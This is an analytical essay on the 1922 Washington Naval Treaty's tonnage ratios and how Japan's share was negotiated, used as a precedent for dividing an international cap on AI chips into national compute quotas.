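# The Washington Naval Treaty ratios as a precedent for dividing capped AI compute

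## The 1922 treaty and the idea of a compute quota

The Washington Naval Treaty limited the size of the battle fleets of the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy. They signed it in February 1922, at the end of a three-month conference in Washington, and it expired at the end of 1936. Each country accepted a ceiling on the total tonnage of its largest warships, in a ratio of roughly 5:5:3:1.75:1.75. When Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, opened the conference, he reminded the delegates that two earlier peace conferences at The Hague had taken up arms limitation and produced only resolutions. His speech appears, with President Harding's, in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921).

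The treaty has lately come up in arguments about artificial intelligence. Some researchers want governments to agree to limit the specialised computer chips that AI systems need. If there were a combined limit for all countries, somebody would have to decide each country's share. With the naval ratios, rival powers agreed on exact shares and remained bound by them for more than a decade.

### What the naval ceilings counted

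The ceilings applied to capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers, which were about as large and as heavily gunned as battleships but had less armour and more speed. The treaty text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), defines a capital ship, for all later construction, as a warship other than an aircraft carrier that displaces more than 10,000 tons or carries a gun of more than 8 inches in calibre (the width of the bore). Other articles barred new warships below this class from exceeding either figure. A navy therefore could not avoid the ceilings by building ships just short of a battleship.

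Most naval staffs of the day judged a fleet by its capital ships. A capital ship's guns outranged those of smaller ships, and its armour kept out most of their fire. In The Dominion's *The British Naval Programme* (1921), Mr Amery, a minister at the British Admiralty, concedes that aircraft or submarines might one day take over, but holds that until then the capital ship would remain "the kernel and pivot of naval warfare". Capital ships also took years to build in a few large yards, so rivals could count them with some confidence.

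Advised by American naval experts, Hughes told the conference that capital-ship tonnage was a fair measure of the relative strength of navies, because smaller craft ought to be in reasonable proportion to the capital ships they served with. This assumed that navies would keep to that proportion, which required either good faith or a second set of limits, but the treaty did not limit the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers or submarines.

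Naval officers disagreed about whether capital-ship tonnage was the right measure. In November 1921 the London *Daily Chronicle* asked several of them about the American plan, and some of their answers are in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. Vice-Admiral Mark Kerr thought tonnage was a sound basis for discussion. Admiral Sir Percy Scott thought building any battleships had become "insane policy" because war at sea and in the air had changed. If Scott was right, the powers were about to divide up ships that were already losing their value.

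Tonnage needed a definition. A ship's displacement is the weight of the water it pushes aside, which equals the ship's own weight. That weight depends on what is on board, and in 1921 the navies did not agree on what to include. According to the National Library of New Zealand's *Smaller Navies*, a report on the negotiations, a ship of 35,000 tons by the British "legend" reckoning came to 37,000 tons by the American one. Over a fleet of 525,000 tons, the same proportional gap comes to 30,000 tons, or most of an extra battleship.

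The negotiators settled on standard displacement, the weight of the ship complete and ready for sea, with her crew, guns, ammunition, stores and drinking water, but without fuel or reserve water for her boilers. The ton was the long ton of 2,240 pounds. Because fuel did not count, a navy with oceans to cross could carry the fuel it needed without using up its tonnage allowance. The new measure applied only to ships completed after the treaty. Ships already in service kept the tonnage their own navies had given them, so the powers drew up their opening lists in national measures.

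### The five ceilings and the limits per ship

Article IV limited each power's replacement tonnage, the total tonnage of capital ships it could own once new ships had replaced old ones. The British government's print of the treaty, HM Stationery Office's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1924), gives the same five figures as the American print. The other columns below are calculated from those figures.

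| Power | Ceiling (tons) | Ratio, with the United States at 5 | Share of the total | Ships of the largest permitted size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 | 30.6% | 15 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 5 | 30.6% | 15 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 | 18.4% | 9 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 | 10.2% | 5 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 | 10.2% | 5 |

The treaty's tonnages give France and Italy 1.67 in the ratio, rather than the 1.75 of the customary 5:5:3:1.75:1.75. The 1.75 probably comes from Hughes's opening offer, which set the eventual ceilings at 500,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 300,000 for Japan, according to a press report held by the National Library of New Zealand. On that scale one unit is 100,000 tons, so the French and Italian ceiling of 175,000 tons is exactly 1.75. The final treaty raised the three larger ceilings by 5 per cent, which would have made that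 figure slightly out of date. This explanation is inferred from the numbers, since the treaty's articles contain tonnages and no ratio. The customary ratio is close enough for discussion, but calculations should start from the tonnages.

The shares in Article IV were ceilings for future fleets that the powers, for the most part, had not yet begun to build. In 1922 the treaty allowed Britain to keep 22 ships totalling 580,450 tons, well over its eventual limit, and the United States 18 ships totalling 500,650 tons, somewhat under its own. A capital ship normally had to be twenty years old before a new one could replace it, and with a few listed exceptions, no power could start building a new one until November 1931.

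The treaty's shares also varied by type of ship. For aircraft carriers, which were then new and experimental, the ceilings were 135,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 81,000 for Japan, and 60,000 each for France and Italy. The ratio among the United States, Britain and Japan was again 5:5:3, but France and Italy each got about 2.2 on the same scale.

The treaty also limited individual ships. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches. The Spectator (1921) observed that 35,000 tons was less than the British battlecruiser *Hood*, which Britain nevertheless kept at 41,200 tons. A power that built every ship to the limit could have fifteen, nine or five ships, depending on its total, as the last column of the table shows. It could choose to build more ships of a smaller size, but it could not use its allowance for a few very large ones. The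 limit per ship was the same for Italy as for Britain, and the powers' allowances differed only in the totals.

The main dates are these:

- **November 1921:** The conference opens in Washington, and Hughes presents the American plan on the first day.
- **February 1922:** The five powers sign. The treaty enters into force in August 1923.
- **1927:** The United States, Britain and Japan meet at Geneva to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and fail to agree.
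- **1930:** The same three powers extend ratios to those ships in a treaty signed in London.
- **December 1934:** Japan gives notice that it will leave the 1922 treaty. Under Article XXIII a power had to give two years' notice, and one power's notice ended the treaty for all five.
- **December 1936:** The treaty expires.

### Compute, and three ways to cap it

Compute is the processing capacity of the specialised chips that developers use to train AI models from data and then run the finished models. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, proposes that governments treat advanced chips much as they treat enriched uranium. One reason it gives is that chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, so governments can control them directly, whereas algorithms and data are intangible. It also cites analyses that found a correlation of over 95 per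 cent between the compute used for a model and the model's scores on standard tests.

That figure is a good reason to use compute as a single measure of strength, though what a given amount of compute can do changes over time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. A chip count is therefore a better guide to how two countries compare in a given year than to what either could do with the same chips five years later.

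The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, which uses the Washington treaty as a warning against signing any AI agreement, argues that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage because parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, are difficult to count in a way that tracks ability. This objection does not apply to a cap on chips, which would not depend on counting parameters. The institute also argues that a research programme in breach of an agreement looks just like one that complies, and this objection is harder to answer.

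*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to verify AI agreements, explains that a compute threshold can refer to either a total amount of computation or a processing speed. The total is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication, and the speed in operations per second (FLOP/s). The two units are easy to confuse. An H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia, performs very roughly 10^15 operations per second. At full speed, a thousand of them would need about twelve days to complete 10^24 operations, and ten thousand would need little more than a day. Real training runs are slower because chips never work at full speed throughout.

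Because chips differ in performance, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, so that a chip with twice the performance of an H100 counts as two. Standard displacement was a similar common unit for ships, and both units require a choice about what to include. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* compares Nvidia's H200 with the 910C, the best chip made by the Chinese company Huawei. The H200 has about 32 per cent more processing power and 50 per cent more memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip moves data in and out of its memory. A 910C therefore counts as about 0.76 of an H200 if the unit is based on processing power and about 0.67 if it is based on bandwidth, so a country with many Huawei chips would prefer to use processing power.

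A compute cap is an agreed ceiling on compute, and there are quite different kinds. One kind, a cap on chips held, limits the stock that the parties have at any moment, measured in H100-equivalents, and is the closest parallel to Article IV.

Another is a cap on annual chip production, which over time also limits holdings. If a country receives a million chips a year and each lasts four years, its holdings will level off at four million. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a commentary on a draft treaty, notes that AI chips typically last only a few years, while factories can keep producing them for many. It singles out the risk that a country joins, builds up a chip industry and then withdraws. A production cap must also specify who receives the chips, because the country that makes a chip is often not the one that uses it.

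The remaining kind of cap limits the computation in a single training run. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, uses "compute cap" in this sense, to mean a ban on developing AI systems above an agreed threshold. Scher and colleagues would likewise prohibit any run above 10^24 operations. Such a rule gives the parties no total to divide, because the limit is the same for every country and one country's permitted runs use up none of another's allowance. It resembles the 35,000-ton limit on each capital ship in Article V, not the national tonnage totals in Article IV. The 1922 ratios bear directly only on caps on holdings or production, which create a total that the parties must divide.

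### Dividing a cap into quotas

A compute quota is one party's share of the chips allowed under a cap. For example, if five states capped their combined holdings at ten million H100-equivalents and divided the total in the proportions of the treaty's Article IV, the two largest quotas would be about 3.06 million each, the third 1.84 million, and the last two 1.02 million each.

A ratio can exist without a quota, as in the export rule the United States issued in January 2026. For each product, the number of chips sold to China could not exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *New AI Chip Export Policy*. The United States set this limit alone, and it did not cover the chips China makes for itself. The Continuations blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* comes closer to a negotiated division. It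 proposes that the United States and China limit the gigawatts of data-centre capacity they add, while other countries, being far behind, could build more. The post gives no figures for anyone's allowance.

Hughes asked the naval powers to take account of their existing strength, including partly built ships, when they set their ceilings. A similar agreement on compute quotas would need a count of chips that rivals accept, and the weaker parties would have to agree to stay weaker. A battleship counted toward a navy's total for twenty years, so the naval shares took little work to maintain in their first decade. Chips wear out or become outdated in a few years, so a compute agreement of the same length would have to hold through several complete replacements of the stock.

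The R Street Institute sees the treaty's failure as inherent in its design, because the powers that had planned their navies around the limits were at a disadvantage as soon as Japan stopped observing them. That may be right about the 1930s, but it leaves out why Japan first accepted three-fifths of the American tonnage when its navy wanted seven-tenths.

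## How existing fleets became the basis of the ratios, 1916–1921

American officials derived Japan's three-fifths ratio from a count of warships in the autumn of 1921. The United States, Japan and Britain had all begun or ordered a new generation of capital ships, so the ratio depended heavily on how the officials counted ships that were only partly built.

### Three building programmes

President Woodrow Wilson, who wanted "incomparably the greatest navy in the world", signed the American naval programme into law in August 1916. It provided for ten battleships and six battlecruisers, and he kept it going after the war. The historian John Maurer explains in The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* that Wilson thought the United States would have to arm for another round of great-power rivalry if it stayed out of the League of Nations. By November 1921 American yards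 had finished one of the sixteen ships, and the government had spent more than $330 million on the other fifteen.

Japan's navy had wanted an "eight-eight" fleet of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers since before the war. The American programme helped Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister, get the money for it. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, notes that every ship had to be less than eight years old. This made the plan far more expensive than building sixteen ships once, because the navy would have to finish two new ones a year for as long as the policy lasted. Japan's naval budget rose from 85 million yen in 1915 to 484 million in 1921, almost a third of the national budget, though wartime inflation accounts for some of the increase.

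Britain ended the war with the largest fleet but little new construction. In 1921 the government asked Parliament to approve four battlecruisers of about 48,000 tons each, and planned four larger battleships for 1922. The eight ships would have cost at least £64 million. British yards had not started building the first four when the conference opened (Dickinson College, *Washington Naval Conference*, 2020).

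All three governments were short of money or political support. British output fell by 9.7 per cent in 1921, and even newspapers that usually supported the navy campaigned against new battleships. The Prime Minister, David Lloyd George, hated the idea of American naval supremacy, but he also feared that a building race with the United States might end in war, as the race with Germany had, and that the Americans might demand harsher repayment terms for Britain's war debts. Japan's economy shrank by more than 8 per cent in the same year, and its government was seeking loans from Wall Street. Katō said he was at his "wit's end" and complained that naval spending had grown faster than the country's wealth.

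The United States had the money for its naval building programme, but Congress was turning against it. Senator William Borah of Idaho introduced a resolution calling on the president to negotiate naval cuts with Britain and Japan, and Congress adopted it by a large majority. Warren Harding, who had succeeded Wilson in March 1921, had campaigned for a big navy and still wanted the six battlecruisers. He gave in and called the conference, but according to the U.S. Naval Institute, he asked for a plan "sufficiently drastic" to prove his sincerity at home and to secure votes in Congress for the ships if other powers refused. A month before the conference, he told a friendly journalist that "if it's a race, then the United States is going to go to it". Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, who discussed the plan with Harding over dinner, did not believe for a moment that Britain or Japan would accept it.

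### What Hughes proposed

Hughes presented the plan on 12 November 1921 to an audience of delegates, admirals, members of Congress and about four hundred journalists. He said it applied four principles. The powers would abandon all their capital-ship programmes, including ships that were only planned. They would also scrap some of their older ships. The plan would take account of each navy's existing strength. Capital-ship tonnage would be the measure of that strength, and each power would be allowed other warships in proportion to that tonnage.

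He then went through the three fleets. The proposal, printed with the two opening speeches in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, lists the following sacrifices, counting new ships at the tonnage they would have had when complete.

| Power | New ships given up | Tons when complete | Older ships scrapped | Tons | Total tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 | 618,000 | 15 | 227,740 | 845,740 |
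| Britain | 4 | 172,000 | 19 | 411,375 | 583,375 |
| Japan | 7 | 289,100 | 10 | 159,828 | 448,928 |
| Total | 26 | 1,079,100 | 44 | 798,943 | 1,878,043 |

Accounts of the speech usually give the number of ships as 66. Dickinson College includes the four new British ships in that figure, but the printed lists add up to 66 (30 American, 19 British and 17 Japanese) only if those four are left out. The tonnage total of nearly 1.9 million includes the four British ships. Japan was also to give up eight ships that it had planned but not started, which neither total includes.

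The sacrifice was smaller than the tonnage suggests. More than half of the tonnage was in unfinished ships, and Britain had already scrapped some of the older ships on its list. The American loss was still real. Hughes told the delegates that some of the fifteen new ships were from 60 to more than 80 per cent complete.

He asked for a halt of at least ten years in capital-ship construction. He wanted a complete stop because he thought one country's programme always led to another's, so competition could not be regulated while it continued. After the halt, a power could start work on a replacement three years before the old ship reached the replacement age of twenty.

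The halt made the opening lists important because the powers would be limited to those ships for a decade. Under the plan, the United States would keep 18 capital ships of 500,650 tons, Britain 22 of 604,450 tons and Japan 10 of 299,700 tons. Britain would have about a fifth more tonnage than the United States until replacement began, although their eventual ceilings were equal. Hughes left France and Italy for later discussion because, he said, the war had distorted the size of their navies.

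### Counting the finished and unfinished ships

Hughes based each power's share on the fleet it already had, with an allowance for the ships it was building. Japan accepted the plan in principle but soon asked for more than 60 per cent of the American tonnage. Hughes replied through his ambassador in Tokyo, in the State Department telegram *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*. "We have not selected a ratio for Japan", he wrote. He explained that his government had used the existing fleets, including the work already done on unfinished ships. On that basis the ratio would be "nearer 10–5 than 10–6", and he had suggested 10–6 "to be very liberal".

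The telegram contains no tonnages. *The Naval Ratio*, an Australian Press Association report from Washington that November, explains that the Americans counted every ship in commission at her full tonnage and every unfinished ship in proportion to the work done.

The same report gives figures for the battleship *West Virginia*, which an American yard launched a week after Hughes's speech. The 32,000-ton ship had cost $15 million so far and needed another $10 million. Measured by money spent, it was 60 per cent complete and added 19,200 tons to the American total. Weight of steel in place or hours of labour would have given a different percentage, and the choice of measure could favour one navy over another.

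The printed proposal gives enough tonnages to reconstruct most of the sum. Each power's completed fleet consists of the ships it would keep plus the older ships it would scrap. The unfinished ships are added to that total.

| | United States | Britain | Japan | Japan as a share of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ships to keep | 500,650 | 604,450 | 299,700 | 59.9% |
| Older ships to scrap | 227,740 | 411,375 | 159,828 | 70.2% |
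| **All completed ships** | **728,390** | **1,015,825** | **459,528** | **63.1%** |
| New ships, at full tonnage | 618,000 | 172,000 | 289,100 | 46.8% |
| **Everything, if finished** | **1,346,390** | **1,187,825** | **748,628** | **55.6%** |

Excluding unfinished ships, Japan's tonnage was 63 per cent of the American total, more than the 60 per cent it was offered. The figure would have been higher if the Americans had accepted Japan's claim that the battleship *Mutsu*, which they listed as unfinished, was already in commission.

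To bring in the unfinished ships, let *a* be the average share of the work done on the American ones and *j* the average share done on the Japanese ones. Then:

Japan's share = (459,528 + 289,100 × *j*) ÷ (728,390 + 618,000 × *a*)

Hughes gave no averages, so the results below rest on assumed values.

| Work done on American ships | Work done on Japanese ships | Japan's share |
|---|---|---|
| Not counted | Not counted | 63.1% |
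| 50% | 50% | 58.2% |
| 50% | 30% | 52.7% |
| 50% | 20% | 49.9% |

"Nearer 10–5 than 10–6" means a Japanese share below 55 per cent. If the new American ships were half finished on average, Japan's share would be that low only if its own new ships were less than about 38 per cent finished. This is believable, because Japan had not laid the keels of two of its seven ships and had only assembled some material for them. But the *Mutsu* was complete or nearly so, and if both countries' ships were equally far along, Japan's share would have been close to 58 per cent. The published figures therefore make Hughes's claim plausible but do not prove it.

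The treatment of unfinished ships affected the size of Japan's eventual fleet. Hughes first proposed a ceiling of 500,000 tons for the United States. Japan would have about 315,000 tons at 63 per cent of that ceiling and 250,000 at 50 per cent, a difference of nearly two battleships of the largest permitted size.

Counting unfinished ships mattered even more between the United States and Britain. Britain's completed capital ships outweighed the American ones by 39 per cent. The United States drew level only if its new ships counted as at least 46 or 47 per cent finished and Britain got no credit for four ships it had not begun. Excluding the old British ships that had already gone for scrap would lower that threshold slightly, but the American claim to equality would still depend on unfinished ships.

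### Why the Americans chose existing strength

The American navy's General Board, a committee of senior officers that advised the Secretary of the Navy, had started instead from what the country needed to face Britain in the Atlantic and Japan in the Pacific. It arrived at ceilings of 1,000,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 600,000 tons for Japan (Braisted 1991, *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*). The American ceiling was 37 per cent above the combined tonnage of all the capital ships the country had in service.

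Theodore Roosevelt Jr., the Assistant Secretary of the Navy, saw that a conference on limiting armaments could not open with a plan to increase them. According to Douglas's *The Submarine and the Washington Conference of 1921*, he turned to William Pratt, a naval officer whose judgement he trusted, and the two developed the idea of basing the ratios on existing naval strength.

Every navy could make a reasonable case based on need. Britain imported much of its food and had an empire to protect. The United States had two coasts and possessions across the Pacific, including the Philippines, and Japan pointed to its geographical position. The powers had no agreed way to compare these needs, and each judged its own dangers, but they could count ships. Hughes told his ambassador that a higher ratio based on "general assumptions of national needs" would restart competitive building. He made the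 same argument in December in a letter to Aristide Briand, the French premier, which appears in the Taranaki Daily News's *Naval Ratio* (1921). He wrote that Britain, Japan and the United States had taken the facts as they were, "without academic discussion of national needs and aspirations".

Hughes's argument was a good negotiating position, but need influenced the ratio more than he admitted. Braisted reports that after the war American naval officers wanted equality with Britain and a navy at least one and two-thirds times the size of Japan's, which is 5:5:3. The General Board's million-ton plan had the same proportions, although the Board also argued at one point for a navy twice as large as Japan's.

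The new principle roughly halved the totals but kept the navy's earlier ratio. A strict count would not have produced 10–6, and Hughes may have been right that it would have given Japan less. He rounded up to 10–6, which was also the ratio his own officers had derived from their war plans.

### Did the freeze reward the biggest builder?

The obvious objection to basing ratios on existing strength is that it rewards the countries that have built the most. A country that showed restraint has to agree not to catch up with those that armed early.

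If the United States, Britain and Japan had scrapped their older ships and finished the new ones on Hughes's list, the United States would have had about 1,119,000 tons of modern capital ships, Britain 776,000 and Japan 589,000. Britain would have fallen to 69 per cent of the American total and Japan to 53 per cent. These figures leave out the eight ships Japan had only planned and the four battleships Britain meant to order in 1922, which would have narrowed the American lead. Under Hughes's plan, Britain started with 121 per cent of the American tonnage and Japan with 60 per cent. The United States gave up the most compared with where it was heading, because it had by far the most ships under construction. A freeze favours countries with finished ships over countries still building them, and in 1921 Britain gained most from that.

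They also assume that Congress would have paid for the American ships. Andrade (1966), in *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937*, thinks this unlikely. He thinks the United States would probably never have completed the 1916 programme, and that even if it had, Japan would probably have built well above three-fifths of American strength. If so, Hughes gave up ships that the United States was not going to have and got a real limit on Japan in return.

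A more serious form of the objection is that a government expecting a freeze has a reason to start ships it cannot afford to finish, because they will increase its share when the counting begins. The American rule reduced this temptation by counting only work already done. It gave no credit for plans and designs, so Britain's new battlecruisers did not raise its strength in the count. To gain under the rule, a government needed time and had to spend heavily on real ships. Harding sent out his invitations in July 1921 and the conference opened in November, which left too little time to build much of a battleship. Four months would be enough, however, for a government to take delivery of a great many AI chips already on order.

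The powers could also accept a freeze that was unfair to some of them because the alternative was a race that Britain and Japan expected to lose. Costlow stresses that American capacity to build ships, as much as the American fleet itself, led them to negotiate. A baseline of existing strength did not directly count that capacity, and if it had, Japan's share would presumably have been smaller. Japan could therefore resent the ratio and still prefer it to a race. A country that expects to be stronger in ten years is much harder to persuade to accept a freeze.

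### Had the powers already decided to stop?

Costlow also argues more broadly that arms control usually ratifies decisions governments have already made. If he is right, the ratios deserve little credit for ending the building race, because it was ending anyway.

He has some good evidence. In 1919 the British government adopted the Ten Year Rule, which required the armed forces to budget on the assumption that there would be no great war for a decade, and deep cuts to the navy followed. The American Congress wanted to balance the budget and satisfy the peace movement. His strongest evidence is that Katō, the architect of the eight-eight fleet, said after hearing about the American invitation that there was "no chance" of building the fleet and that he wanted to scrap it when he could.

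The argument is weaker for Britain and the United States. The British government was asking Parliament for the largest battlecruisers in the world two years after it adopted the Ten Year Rule, so the rule cannot have settled the question of capital ships. The United States had fifteen ships under construction, and its president wanted to keep six of them. Andrade's judgement that Congress would have let the programme die supports Costlow, but it seems to rest partly on Congress's later refusal to build even up to the treaty limits. Costlow says Congress held back in the 1920s and 1930s because it expected further naval treaties, which is a reason to distrust that inference. It is hard to know what Congress would have voted for with no treaty and with Japan still building.

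Costlow's two points are also hard to reconcile. If Britain and Japan came to Washington because they feared American shipbuilding, they did not believe that the United States had decided to stop building. It seems more accurate to say that all three governments wanted to spend less but none was willing to stop alone. Hughes told the delegates in his speech that no single power should have to make these sacrifices by itself. The conference assured each government that the other two would stop too, which no domestic budget decision could do.

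Even where Costlow is right about the halt, his claim does not cover the ratio. Katō had given up on sixteen new ships, but neither he nor his government had decided before the conference that Japan should have three-fifths of the American tonnage. The Japanese navy's rule called for at least seven-tenths.

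## Why Japan asked for 70 per cent: how much an inferior fleet needs

The Japanese navy wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage because its officers believed this was the smallest fleet that could defeat an American attack in the western Pacific. They had held to that figure since 1907, fourteen years before Hughes offered them 60 per cent.

### Where the rule came from

In 1907 Japan's highest council of state approved an Imperial National Defence Policy. The historian Sadao Asada explains in *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (edited by Goldstein and Maurer, 1994) that by then the navy had three linked guidelines: it needed 70 per cent of the American fleet's strength, it would build the eight-eight fleet to reach that ratio, and it would treat the United States as its "hypothetical enemy".

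At first, Japanese naval planners treated the United States as a hypothetical enemy mainly to justify their budget. They chose whichever country could bring the greatest force against Japan, friendly or not, and a large American fleet justified a large Japanese one. By 1918 more officers thought a war likely, after quarrels over Japanese expansion in China and Siberia and over anti-Japanese agitation in California. The navy kept the 70 per cent figure even though its reason for it had changed, so the figure may have started partly as a way to ask for money.

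The war plan behind the figure came from the Naval Staff College in Tokyo. Mark Peattie's *Akiyama Saneyuki and Japanese Naval Doctrine* (U.S. Naval Institute) credits three instructors who worked there between 1900 and 1912: Satō Tetsutarō, who lectured on grand strategy; Suzuki Kantarō, an expert on torpedoes; and Akiyama Saneyuki. Under their plan, destroyers and torpedo boats would wear down an enemy fleet as it approached Japan, and then the Japanese battleships would fight what was left. Akiyama had drafted a similar plan for the Battle of Tsushima in 1905, in which Japan destroyed a Russian fleet that had sailed halfway round the world. Satō and Akiyama probably also helped set the 70 per cent figure, since it fits their plan and the navy adopted it while they were teaching.

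### The three-to-two premise

The 70 per cent doctrine rested on the assumption that a fleet approaching Japan would need to be at least 50 per cent stronger than the fleet defending it. By this reasoning, Japan needed a fleet more than two-thirds the size of the American one. At a ratio of 10:7, the American fleet would be 43 per cent stronger, which is slightly too little, while at 10:6 it would be 67 per cent stronger, which is more than enough.

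| Japan's share | American superiority | Japanese tonnage, if the United States has 525,000 | Can the Americans attack, on the 3:2 premise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.67 | 315,000 | Yes |
| 66.7% | 1.50 | 350,000 | Borderline |
| 70% | 1.43 | 367,500 | No |

Japan's eventual ceiling was 35,000 tons below the dividing line, the weight of one battleship of the largest size the treaty allowed. Nobody could predict the result of a fleet battle to within one ship, but Japanese officers came to see the gap between 60 and 70 per cent as the difference between defeat and victory. Asada calls their attachment to 70 per cent "an obsession".

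The idea behind the 70 per cent figure was more reasonable than the exact number. The Japanese navy described its aim as "a strength insufficient to attack and adequate for defense". Under this idea, called strategic sufficiency, a smaller force is enough if it can defeat an attack, whatever the ratio between the two sides' total forces. A country that accepts this can agree to a smaller fleet than its rival's and still be secure, as long as its share stays above some minimum.

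Japan's delegates also made a simpler argument, that their navy already had 70 per cent of American strength. According to 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021), they put the existing strengths of Britain, the United States and Japan at 147:100:70.5. The American lists give lower figures, with Japan at 63 per cent of the American tonnage in completed ships, or about 68 per cent if the disputed *Mutsu* is included.

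### What the defender gains from distance

Unlike a defending army, a defending fleet has no hills, rivers or trenches to use on the open sea, so its advantage comes almost entirely from the attacker's journey. The Philippines are about 7,000 miles from California but less than 1,400 miles from Japan's main naval bases.

An American fleet crossing the Pacific would have had as much trouble with repairs as with fuel. In his chapter for Goldstein and Maurer, Braisted reports an American estimate from September 1922 that the crossing would take 35 per cent of the country's merchant ships and all its tankers. A damaged Japanese battleship could be back in a home dockyard within days, but the Americans had no dock in the western Pacific for their largest ships. They would have to build a floating dock, which would take eighteen months, and tow it across the ocean.

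The American fleet also had two oceans to guard. In 1919 the navy placed half its battleships in the Pacific. A few years later it had the twelve most powerful there and six older ones in the Atlantic. The two groups could join through the Panama Canal, but this took time. A plan drawn up after the treaty assumed that the navy would send preliminary orders forty days before operations began and finish assembling its force at Hawaii ten days after they began. Officers knew that a government trying to avoid a war was unlikely to let them start so early.

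Zimm's *American Calculations of Battleline Strength, 1941-2* describes American planners' rule of thumb that a fleet lost 10 per cent of its effectiveness for every 1,000 nautical miles from its main base. The loss came from poor maintenance, marine growth on the hulls, lower morale and enemy attacks on the way. At 3,000 miles, ten units of American strength would shrink to seven. A ratio of 10:7 would therefore become 7:7, an even fight, while 10:6 would become 7:6, an American advantage of about 17 per cent.

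These results depend on the assumed distance of 3,000 miles. Hawaii is about 3,300 miles from Guam and 4,800 from Manila, according to an American naval commentary in Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922* (1922). The rule was also vague about whether each 10 per cent was subtracted from the original strength or from what remained. Zimm thinks planners usually subtracted from the original. The table shows both versions for a fleet that leaves Hawaii with ten units of strength.

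| Destination | Miles from Hawaii | Strength left, 10% of the original lost each time | Strength left, 10% of the remainder lost each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zimm's example | 3,000 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| Guam | 3,300 | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| Manila | 4,800 | 5.2 | 6.0 |

Under either version of the rule, a Japanese fleet of six would at least equal the American one off Manila. By this rule 60 per cent was enough to defend the waters around the Philippines, so Japan was asking for more than it needed. If the main American base was in California, as it arguably was while Hawaii lacked proper facilities, the usual version would leave the Americans only three of their ten units at Manila, though it is doubtful that anyone trusted the rule over that distance.

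### A fleet that arrives in two halves

Simple ratios understate how much strength a fleet loses by splitting up. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester explained why in 1914, in what is now called his square law. He assumed that every ship can fire at any enemy ship, so each side loses ships at a rate proportional to the number of enemy ships still firing. The larger fleet therefore loses ships more slowly than the smaller one, and its advantage grows as the battle goes on.

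If *A* and *B* are the numbers of equally good ships on each side, *A*² − *B*² stays the same throughout the battle. When the larger fleet has destroyed the smaller one, it has √(*A*² − *B*²) ships left. A fleet's fighting strength therefore increases with the square of its number of ships. A fleet with 60 per cent of its enemy's ships has 36 per cent of its fighting strength, and a fleet with 70 per cent has 49 per cent. The extra ten percentage points Japan wanted would have raised its strength by more than a third.

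Suppose an American fleet of ten arrives in two halves of five, and Japan can fight the first half before the second appears.

| | Japan has 7 | Japan has 6 |
|---|---|---|
| First battle, against 5 | Japan wins with √(49 − 25) ≈ 4.9 left | Japan wins with √(36 − 25) ≈ 3.3 left |
| Second battle, against 5 | The United States wins with √(25 − 24) = 1 left | The United States wins with √(25 − 11) ≈ 3.7 left |
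| One battle against all 10 | The United States wins with √(100 − 49) ≈ 7.1 left | The United States wins with √(100 − 36) = 8 left |

A Japanese fleet of seven would lose badly to ten American ships at once, but would nearly destroy all ten if it fought them in two groups of five, one after the other. A fleet of six could beat the first group but would then have too little left to beat the second. To break even, Japan would need √(25 + 25) ships, or 7.07, which is very close to 70 per cent of the American fleet.

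The striking match comes from splitting the American fleet evenly. With twelve battleships in one ocean and six in the other, a total American strength of 10 would divide into about 6.7 and 3.3, and Japan would need almost 7.5 to break even. The example also assumes that the first half fights to the end instead of waiting for the second, as a sensible admiral would. According to Asada, the Japanese navy derived its 70 per cent figure from the 50 per cent premise.

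Under Lanchester's law, the effect of distance also depends on how the voyage weakens a fleet. If breakdowns and sinkings reduce ten ships to seven, a Japanese fleet of seven is their equal. If all ten arrive but fire only 70 per cent as effectively, they are worth √(0.7 × 100), or about 8.4 ships in full order, and should beat seven comfortably. The distance rule combined both kinds of loss, so 7:7 need not have meant an even fight.

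### Why no ratio suited both navies

The American navy had made similar calculations. In February 1920 Admiral Robert Coontz, its most senior officer, said the United States needed a three-to-two superiority over Japan to make up for poor American bases in the Pacific. He also thought an American fleet two-thirds as strong as Britain's could still stop the British from using their bases in the western Atlantic. Coontz was claiming the same defender's advantage against Britain that Japan claimed against the United States.

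Japan's navy obtained a copy of a confidential American war plan in October 1920 and gathered from its intelligence that the Americans wanted an advantage of at least three to two. Vice-Admiral Katō Kanji, the chief naval expert in Japan's delegation at Washington and a fierce opponent of the 60 per cent ratio, was not surprised that the two staffs agreed. He said that planners who began from the same premises and good data were bound to reach "identical conclusions", which was why one side insisted on 60 per cent and the other on 70.

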